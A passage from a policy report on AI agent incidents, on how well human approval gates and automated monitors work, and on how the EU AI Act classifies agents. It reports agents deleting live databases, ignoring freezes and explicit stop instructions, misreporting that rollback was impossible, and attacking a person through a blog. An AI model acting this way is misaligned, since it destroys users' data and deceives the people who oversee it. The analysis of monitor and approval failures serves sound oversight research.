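Recovery also depends on people knowing that it is possible. Lemkin's agent told him he had no working rollback when he did. Crane went back to a three-month-old copy while Railway still held the recent data. If either had given up, a recoverable loss might have become permanent. Information about what is recoverable should come from the system that stores the data, since an agent that has just deleted something by mistake may be wrong about this too.

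An operator can delete a post within seconds, but people may already have read, copied or quoted it. A 48-hour delay would help only before publication, with the post held as a draft until someone had read it. MJ Rathbun's operator could easily have arranged this, but had set up the blog to avoid getting messages from the agent.

### Permissions and instructions

Ordinary access controls would probably have prevented the harm to PocketOS, since a token limited to web domains could not have deleted a database. Replit's development agent could not have wiped live data if it had had no access to it. At AWS, a second reviewer might have questioned a plan to delete the environment, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

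Written instructions were a poor substitute for controls enforced by software. The freeze at Replit was a request to the model that the software did not enforce. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that limits should be enforced through the access tokens and interfaces the agent uses.

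Access controls would have helped Shambaugh much less. The virtual machine protected the operator, as intended, but the agent harmed Shambaugh through a blog that the operator wanted it to write. A company can remove powers that an agent does not need, but when a harmful action uses a power that the task requires, someone has to check the action itself.

### Plain engineering failures?

Amazon's defence suggests a more general objection, that these incidents have little to do with AI. Engineers have long known that backups belong in a separate place, that passwords should give as little access as possible, and that nobody should experiment on a live database. People delete databases by mistake too. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the agent's request exactly as it would one from an ordinary automated script. If careless permissions are the problem, the remedy is better engineering,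 and a new legal category for agents would be a distraction.

The usual reply is that the agent chose the destructive step, since nobody at PocketOS asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab accepts this point, writing that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and judged deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something else. An ordinary script that met the same credential mismatch would have stopped with an error message instead of searching other files for a password. An excessive permission can be harmless for years if the only software that uses it does one fixed thing, but it becomes much more dangerous once an agent can look for it and improvise.

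Human engineers improvise too, and companies restrict their access for that reason, so the remedies are familiar. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. An engineer who finds a password in an unrelated file has more time than that to consider whether to use it, and colleagues have more time to object.

The reply is strongest for PocketOS and Replit, where the agents acted against or well beyond their instructions. It is weaker for Kiro, because it depends on the anonymous account of what the agent did. For MJ Rathbun, it depends on whether the operator is telling the truth.

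So the critics are largely right about the remedy for the deletions, but the agents' conduct is a reason to apply it more strictly. A delay on deletions, an access token with narrower permissions or a second reviewer would have dealt with most of the damage to data and systems, whatever the agents' risk class. The OpenClaw case is harder, whether or not the agent counts as high-risk. Its operator was anonymous and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A regulator would have had trouble finding anyone on whom to enforce a duty.

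### Four incidents and no rate

These cases cannot show how often agents do such things, because they became public for reasons that had little to do with how typical they were. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The AWS outage prompted no customer inquiries, by Amazon's account, and became widely known after employees talked to a newspaper. Other cases surely exist. Within days of reading about Replit, Vanlightly came across another, in which Google's Gemini agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

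The known cases are an undercount, because a small firm whose agent wipes its records may never tell anyone. Agents also carry out many deletions that their users wanted, and these go unreported too. Calculating how often agents delete the wrong thing would require counts of both unwanted and wanted deletions, and comparing agents with human engineers would require the same counts for engineers with similar access.

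## How often agents act irreversibly, and whether human approval works

Companies that supply the models can count actions that incident reports leave out, because every tool call by a customer's agent starts as output from the model. Anthropic published such a count in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers' software uses its Claude models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

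If that is right, asking a person to approve each irreversible action would take little time. But the evidence suggests that the person might not notice a bad one.

### How Anthropic rated a million actions

Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude rate each one in context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude scored risk from 1, for actions that would have no consequences if they went wrong, to 10, for those that could cause substantial harm. It scored autonomy on the same scale, with low scores for agents that appeared to be following explicit human instructions and high scores for those operating independently. Claude also judged whether the action was reversible, whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

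Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Most actions scored low for risk. Attempts to plant backdoors that steal access keys were among the riskiest groups, with an average score of 6.0, though the researchers suspect that many were security tests. Deploying fixes to live web applications, the closest match to the incidents at Replit and Amazon, averaged 3.6. Agents trading cryptocurrency on their own averaged only 2.2, which seems low given that trading losses can be permanent. The researchers consider the scores useful for comparing actions but don't rely heavily on any single score.

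The traffic comes from one company and covers only late 2025 to early 2026. When the researchers checked the ratings, they also found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper limits.

Reversibility is even harder to judge from a tool call, because it depends on the system that receives the call. A rater who saw only the command that deleted PocketOS's database would have given it the same label before and after Railway added its 48-hour delay. The 0.8% therefore estimates the share of actions that looked irreversible, and the true share could be higher or lower. The researchers also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, or whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's output before it took effect.

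Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Many such emails are harmless, so the share of actions that are both irreversible and consequential is presumably smaller than the share that are irreversible.

### One action in 125

Opponents of a special regime for agents can point out that more than 99% of the actions looked reversible, and supporters can point out that a rate of 0.8% means 80,000 irreversible actions in every ten million. Both are correct, but neither figure measures harm, because users probably wanted most of the irreversible actions. The study did not measure how many were mistakes. At a hypothetical rate of one in a hundred, ten million actions would include 800 irreversible mistakes.

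The share of actions that are irreversible can also differ greatly from the share of jobs or agents that include such an action. If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible occurred at random, a job of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they surely cluster. A coding agent might edit files 200 times without doing anything irreversible, while a customer-service agent might make three calls, to look up an order, check the refund policy and send an email, of which only the email is irreversible. The coding job then has 200 chances of appearing in a sample of tool calls and the customer-service job has three. Anthropic warns that its method over-represents agents that take many steps. The share of agents that sometimes act irreversibly could therefore be far above 0.8%.

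A duty attached to irreversible actions would apply to about one call in 125, so the burden looks small. But that share is a poor guide to how many agents a high-risk class would cover.

The rate may also have risen since. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides independent evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of tool packages that let an agent make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a rough guide to use, and the paper leaves the reversibility of actions to future work. But agents with more power to act will probably take more irreversible actions.

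### What people do at an approval gate

The usual remedy is an approval gate, which is also one way to provide the human oversight the EU requires for high-risk systems. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

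Such a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is unaffected by boredom, approved 99.1% of requests by its coding agent Codex to act outside a sandbox (a sealed-off working area). To test whether people are paying attention, someone has to include a request they should refuse, without telling them.

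Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers. While each of them was working on a coding task, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so adding their review to it would have gained almost nothing. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

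In the earlier example, a check had to catch about 43% of errors to make the irreversible action worth taking. A reviewer who catches 13.6% leaves the expected value at about −45, which is better than the −55 without a check but still a loss. A reviewer who catches 5% brings it to −57.5, which is worse than having no check.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results to explain why the automated check was becoming the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. The decline over a session may partly be due to people who approve without reading, since they get through requests faster and so account for more of the later ones. But even if the true figure were three times the reported 13.6%, it would still be below 43%.

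Older research also suggests that human approval can be unreliable. Psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking, long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) draws on this work and on studies of security prompts. Those studies found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tend to accept consent requests that look like familiar boilerplate. How well a warning works depends heavily on its design, so better approval gates may be possible.

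Programmers report similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, though, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

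Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's usage study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action.

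Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is reasonable for ordinary coding, where programmers can easily reverse most edits. When an action is irreversible, users may step in too late, as they would have at PocketOS. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive, so the interruptions do not show that they were watching for danger.

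### Asking only about serious actions

The obvious improvement is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, while a reviewer who gets three hundred is clicking "Approve" by reflex when the malicious action arrives. The example is plausible, but the paper's results come from modelling, with no human subjects.

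At Anthropic's rate, someone who now approves 250 actions a day would see about two requests if the agent asked only about irreversible ones. People may take unusual requests more seriously, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. But users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

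A person or a system has to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, classifies financial transactions, sent messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. Coding agents routinely overwrite files, so requiring approval for everything on that list would bring back many of the unwanted requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI use a second model, instead of a person, to decide whether an action can go ahead. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often this way. But when Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

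Human approval also fails when the request doesn't show what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A list of the tables from which the online shop's merge script would delete records might have revealed that gift-card balances were at stake.

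According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this weakness by wearing reviewers down or showing them a harmless-looking summary.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three kinds of gate on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

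| Type of gate | Average requests seen | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model passes some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

Asking for approval less often did not help here. In the second group, seven of the ten requests were for excessive actions, and people approved nearly half of those. In the third group, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up.

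The experiment was small, and random assignment ended before all the rule-setters had joined. Some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, like phoning the airport to confirm a flight. More importantly, 18 requests are probably too few to wear anyone out, so the experiment could not show the main benefit people expect from asking for approval only rarely. A better test would follow people through weeks of ordinary work, with some approving every step and others approving only irreversible actions. It would also slip in an occasional request that they should refuse.

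Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers under either of the first two arrangements. They read plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, which may be easier to judge than computer commands. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure this was the reason.

### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent may have trouble finding out which approval gates it has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers.

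Some coding agents required confirmation before they edited files or executed commands, and some browser agents asked only before serious steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, worked by itself once given a task, and users could not easily intervene until it finished. On several platforms for building business agents, people set the triggers and limits during design, but the finished agent could then run without anyone involved whenever an email arrived or a record changed. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that acted autonomously had none.

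Information about safety was scarcer. The index has eight safety fields for each of 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself. A report on the underlying model does not cover the tools and permissions an agent adds.

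These gaps strengthen the case for a narrow duty on providers to publish such information. The index records only what its compilers could find, so some developers may have run tests that they did not publish. The compilers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

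## How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

How often an agent acts irreversibly, and how well people check it, has no bearing on its risk class under the EU AI Act. A provider works out the class by asking four questions in order:

1. Is the agent an AI system?
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1))?
3. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III (Article 6(2))?
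4. If so, does an exemption apply (Article 6(3))?

Three examples illustrate the test: an agent that screens job applicants, one that pays a company's invoices, and one that writes and deploys code.

### Three agents take the test

All three are AI systems. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every part of this definition. A script that pays every approved invoice on its due date does not meet it, because the script follows fixed rules and infers nothing. The Act therefore does not apply to the script, even if it moves large sums of money.

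Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses can be high-risk under this rule, but none of the three agents is. Even an agent that writes software for an insulin pump is probably a tool for making the device rather than part of it, although the finished software must pass the device's checks.

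*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. A system that serves only non-safety purposes, such as automation, convenience or efficiency, is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive.

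An agent that screens job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list, because the employment area includes systems for recruiting or selecting people. Nannini and colleagues add that this holds whatever the provider calls the technology.

The invoice agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. The nearest use on the list is assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the draft guidelines, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, so the agent could check a supplier's finances before paying without falling into that category. If it also assessed whether individual customers were good credit risks, it would be high-risk.

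For the coding agent, the nearest high-risk area is critical infrastructure, but that covers only safety components, for example in the supply of water or electricity. The employment area includes some ways of allocating work, so an agent that assigned bugs to engineers according to their past performance might be high-risk, though its ability to delete the live database would not affect its classification.

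Only the recruitment agent reaches the last question. A provider can exempt a listed system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment.

The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. An agent that only puts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks candidates is high-risk because it profiles them. A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database.

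Providers answer all these questions before sale, based on the purpose they have specified. If a deployer later uses the coding agent to rank applicants, the deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the EU's Omnibus, the original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the draft guidelines also presume general-purpose systems to be high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses.

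### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues published their taxonomy of nine kinds of agent in April 2026, before the draft guidelines and the final Omnibus. In the table, NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, and "none listed" means the researchers name no high-risk trigger.

| Agent | Examples of its actions | High-risk? | Other EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Processes refunds, changes orders | Only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions | Data protection, platform law |
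| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejections | Yes | Data protection, including limits on automated decisions |
| Coding | Commits code, deploys it to staging | None listed | Cyber Resilience Act, if the code goes into digital products |
| Finance | Triggers payments, reconciles accounts | Only if it assesses creditworthiness | Data protection, investment law if it gives investment advice |
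| Sales and marketing | Drafts messages, manages advertising | None listed | Data protection, platform law |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Only if it feeds high-risk decisions | Copyright, Data Act |
| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | Only in critical infrastructure | NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, manages appointments | Yes, if it is a medical device | Medical device law, data protection |
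| Personal assistant | Archives email, books travel | None listed | Data protection |

The researchers write that an agent's legal position depends on the area it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. The kind of action hardly affects the risk class, though. Refunds, payments, deployments and restarts all change something outside the agent, but none of them makes it high-risk. The actions matter more in determining which other laws apply. For instance, payment law applies when an agent uses a payment gateway, and the Digital Services Act applies when it publishes on a platform.

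### Human involvement and linked actions

The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, address both autonomy and action chains. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading.

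In paragraph 70, the European Commission states that classification under Annex III depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". The passage seems to be aimed at providers who might add a human reviewer to escape the high-risk class, but the same reasoning means that removing all human involvement cannot put an agent into that class. The coding agent is therefore classified the same way whether it asks for approval before each deployment or runs unattended all night.

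The evidence on approval gates supports half of this rule. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is a good reason not to let providers avoid a regulatory class by adding an "Approve" button. But it doesn't justify ignoring what an unlisted agent can do with no reviewer at all.

Autonomy matters in other parts of the Act. Under paragraph 71, the degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a listed system performs only preparatory or narrow procedural tasks and so qualifies for an exemption. If an agent is high-risk, the Act requires human oversight that matches its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Autonomy can also affect whether the underlying model is considered to pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's page on agents. The recruitment agent may therefore need closer oversight if it acts more independently,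 but the oversight requirement does not apply to the coding agent because it is not high-risk.

Paragraph 75 deals with systems made of several parts. Suppose a provider sells its recruitment agent as four modules, which read CVs, score them, schedule interviews and write to candidates. The European Commission would assess the modules together, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting up a system. A module that could claim an exemption on its own loses it if the combined system influences key aspects of the hiring decision. A truly separable part, such as one that only books a meeting room, can stay outside the high-risk class.

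The paragraph explicitly applies this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", but only if the actions together serve a listed purpose. The principle does not cover the online shop assistant's linked query, script, test and deletion, because together they serve to merge duplicate accounts, which Annex III does not list. The Commission accepts that a chain of actions can have an effect that no single step has, but it uses this only to identify listed uses that someone has split up.

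### Autonomy and reversibility as criteria

The Act already treats autonomy and reversibility as signs of risk, but it does so in Article 7, which covers changes to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission may add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from the uses already listed.

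The Commission must consider eleven criteria in Article 7(2) when it judges the risk. One is how far the system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it. Another is how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed with the technical means available. The reversibility criterion fits the case of Railway, whose 48-hour delay made the same deletion reversible. However, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

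The Act already includes two of the reasons for more scrutiny, autonomy and irreversibility, but they do not count for an agent outside the eight areas. Tidying a shop's customer records falls in none of these areas, so the Commission could not add that use to the high-risk list even if the agents were fully autonomous and every deletion was permanent. It would have more room to add an agent that cancels people's phone or electricity contracts, since essential private services are one of the areas.

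The harm condition is a further obstacle. Most of what a coding agent can destroy is commercial data, which is not a matter of health or safety. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so wiping thousands of gift-card balances might count as harm to a fundamental right. But the Commission would have to find that harm as serious as, for example, the wrongful refusal of a welfare benefit.

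Amendments within the existing areas are fairly quick. The Commission adopts a delegated act (an amendment made under powers the legislature has given it), and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Adding a new area requires ordinary legislation.

### The Commission's first review

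The European Commission must assess every year whether the list of uses needs to change. Its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), is dated 20 May 2026 and does not mention AI agents.

Timing partly explains this. The Commission analysed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mostly on media coverage. It included only incidents reported by 31 May 2025, to leave enough time for the analysis. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's records in July 2025, and the incidents at Amazon and PocketOS and the OpenClaw agent's attack came after that.

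The Commission's method would probably have excluded these incidents anyway. The Commission first sorted the incidents it reviewed by the part of the Act that might apply, then analysed only those that might involve a banned practice or an Annex III area. About a tenth of the total seemed to fall under the Annex III areas. The Commission would most naturally have put a deleted company database in the group it set aside as outside the Act's scope. This kind of review can identify uses missing from an existing area, but it is poorly suited to showing that Annex III needs a new area.

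Many of the member states at the Commission's meetings saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought it was too early, mainly because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, and around 20% of respondents suggested new uses, broader uses or new areas. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as content with the list, so the remaining 80% is weak evidence of approval.

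One member state proposed considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could, among other things, compromise databases. The European Commission answered that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk well enough, but marked the idea for further monitoring. Even this ban would not have covered a coding agent that deletes data by mistake, because such an agent is not malware.

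The report requires additions to the list to rest on more than "technological novelty or public concern". The Commission wants a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed. Supporters of adding agents would struggle to show this with a handful of incidents and no failure rate.

The next annual assessment is due in 2026 and could cover the later incidents, but the Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until 2 August 2028. According to the Commission's page on agents, its AI Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for the risks "if need be". The office has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

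### When the rules start

The European Union's Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying to Annex III systems that August.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for agents that interact with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
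| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products and their safety components |

The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

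The recruitment agent's provider therefore has until at least December 2027 to comply. A system on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. This could matter a good deal, because agents often outlast the models they run on.

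The invoice and coding agents have no high-risk deadline. At most, the transparency duties apply to them.

### A gap or a deliberate limit?

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that systems with "significant real-world impact" could fall outside the Act's core obligations. They argue that the strictest requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, and that high-risk status depends on a purpose that is hard to pin down in advance for an adaptable, general-purpose agent.

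They also doubt that the requirements would work well for agents that are classified as high-risk. Accuracy, for example, requires a clear standard for correct output, which many agent tasks lack. They think the robustness requirement comes closest to what is needed. Under the Act, high-risk systems must withstand errors and faults as well as possible, and backup plans are one way to achieve this. PocketOS seems to have lacked such a plan, but the duty falls on the provider of the AI system, and the backups that seemed to be missing were the hosting company's responsibility.

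On the other reading, the Act's omission of these agents is deliberate, and the European Commission defends the closed list as proportionate. The last criterion in Article 7(2) is how far existing EU law already prevents the risk or gives people redress. The Commission used the same reasoning in its answer on malware.

How convincing this is depends on what the other laws cover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a surprising amount. It requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss and destruction, and to be able to restore access to it promptly after an incident. Gift-card balances belong to identifiable customers, so an EU shop that lost them with no usable backup could well be in breach.

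Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on autonomy. A company that has a person make the final hiring decisions may avoid this restriction, though its recruitment agent remains high-risk under the AI Act.

Data protection law covers the shop's deletion only because the records are about people. If the same agent wiped the shop's product designs, the GDPR would not apply. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers, including many cloud hosts, to manage backups and plan for recovery, but it does not cover every company that uses an agent. Payment law gives the invoice agent's owner limited protection because it deals mainly with payments the account holder did not authorise. A company that lets an agent use its bank account has probably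 authorised the agent's payments, including mistaken ones.

These duties fall mostly on organisations that hold the data or run the service, which are often not the agent's provider. Product liability law may make the provider pay compensation after harm occurs. However, the AI Act does not require the provider of an unlisted coding agent to measure how often the agent deletes the wrong thing, or to build in an approval gate, before selling it. This leaves a gap in regulation, but a much smaller one than if no rules applied.

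This outcome is also only partly deliberate. The legislature chose to regulate by use, but the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents of this kind were in common use. Better evidence of intent comes from 2026, when the European Union amended the Act through the Omnibus and left Annex III and Article 7 unchanged. The term "Agentic AI" now appears in the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, where it has no effect on an agent's class. This is only modest evidence that lawmakers were content with the limits of Annex III, because the Omnibus was meant to simplify the rules.

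The same amendment shows that the Act can regulate what a system is able to do, whatever its intended purpose or sector. It bans the sale of AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both systems intended for this and any system whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and that lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for agents could require safeguards wherever a destructive action is a foreseeable result of the design, without classifying any agent as high-risk. That rule would be harder to write because users want most of the deletions and payments that agents carry out, while hardly anyone has a good reason to make sexual images of people without their consent.

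## High-risk by default: the European Commission's draft presumption

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 already contains a default of sorts, although it does not concern destructive actions. If a provider markets an AI system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the uses in Annex III, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk, even if nobody has used it for any of them, such as screening job applicants.

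Until then, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by describing its agent's purpose differently. Under paragraph 12, the answer depends on everything the provider publishes or signs, including instructions, contracts, usage policies and advertising. A clause in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment is not enough if the sales page shows the agent ranking CVs. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. The presumption applies "in particular" where the listed uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do, which is true of most agents built on a modern language model.

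The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. The guidelines are not binding, but Secure Privacy advises that a provider who departs from them will need documented reasons to defend the decision.

A provider might also challenge paragraph 12 in court. The Act bases the intended purpose on what the provider specifies, and the draft says that foreseeable misuse lies outside that purpose. Yet when a provider has not specified whether a use is intended, paragraph 12 relies partly on what is foreseeable. A company that advertises an agent for "any office task" has arguably specified hiring as one of its uses. The Commission's reading is harder to defend when the provider has made no such broad claim.

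The paragraph may still change, because the guidelines were apparently still in draft in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no final version among that month's developments. It also reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, discussed AI agents on 16 November as a possible subject for future advice.

### Broad purposes and dangerous powers

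Suppose a company sells a writing assistant for "everything your business does". The assistant can read any document the user opens and suggest text, but it cannot send, delete or buy anything. The company's materials never mention recruitment. Under paragraph 12 the assistant is high-risk, because a manager could easily paste in CVs and ask it to rank them.

The online shop's coding assistant, which can delete the live database, stays outside the high-risk class because its advertised purposes are narrow and unlisted.

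This result is reasonable if the aim is to stop providers from selling hiring tools under another name. A manager who ranks applicants with a writing assistant can treat them just as unfairly as one who uses specialised software. But the range of uses an agent is meant for is a poor guide to whether it can do something irreversible.

The way out of the presumption has the same weakness. A general-purpose agent with access to a company's bank account and servers can avoid high-risk status and keep all its powers if its provider clearly excludes every listed use in all its materials.

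A month before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues described the choice facing companies that build general agent platforms. These companies cannot predict what their customers will do, so they can either exclude sensitive uses, by contract and by technical means, or build for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. Paragraph 12 makes the first option attractive, because careful drafting costs much less than compliance. If a customer uses the agent for hiring anyway, the provider's duties pass to the customer, who knows much less about how the agent works.

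### What the duties would require of a coding agent

If legislators went further than paragraph 12 and made the shop's coding assistant high-risk because of what it can do, its provider would have to set up a risk management system and run it continuously for the life of the product. Nannini and colleagues explain that this process must take account of the agent's autonomy, so the provider would have to consider which actions the agent takes without approval.

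However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The out-of-date test copy belonged to the shop. The provider could have made the assistant compare the two databases before running a script, but only if it had thought of that failure. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty reaches harm that the provider did not anticipate.

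Logging is a better fit, though it would have identified the damaging command only after the gift-card balances were gone.

The accuracy requirement is harder to apply to agents. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The provider of a credit-scoring model can test it on loans whose outcome is known. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, which has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is correct. The Act also requires consistent performance, but this does not help, because testers usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

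Accuracy is easier to measure for destructive actions because the outcome can be checked, such as whether a merged account kept its gift-card balance. A provider that could not give an accuracy figure for whole jobs might still report how often its agent deletes something the user wanted to keep.

High-risk systems also need human oversight, including a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. An agent may have no safe state to return to. If the engineer had stopped the merge halfway, the balances on the accounts already deleted would still have been lost. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic cut-off works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) identifies speed as a further obstacle.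 The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, which would have left little time for anyone to stop it.

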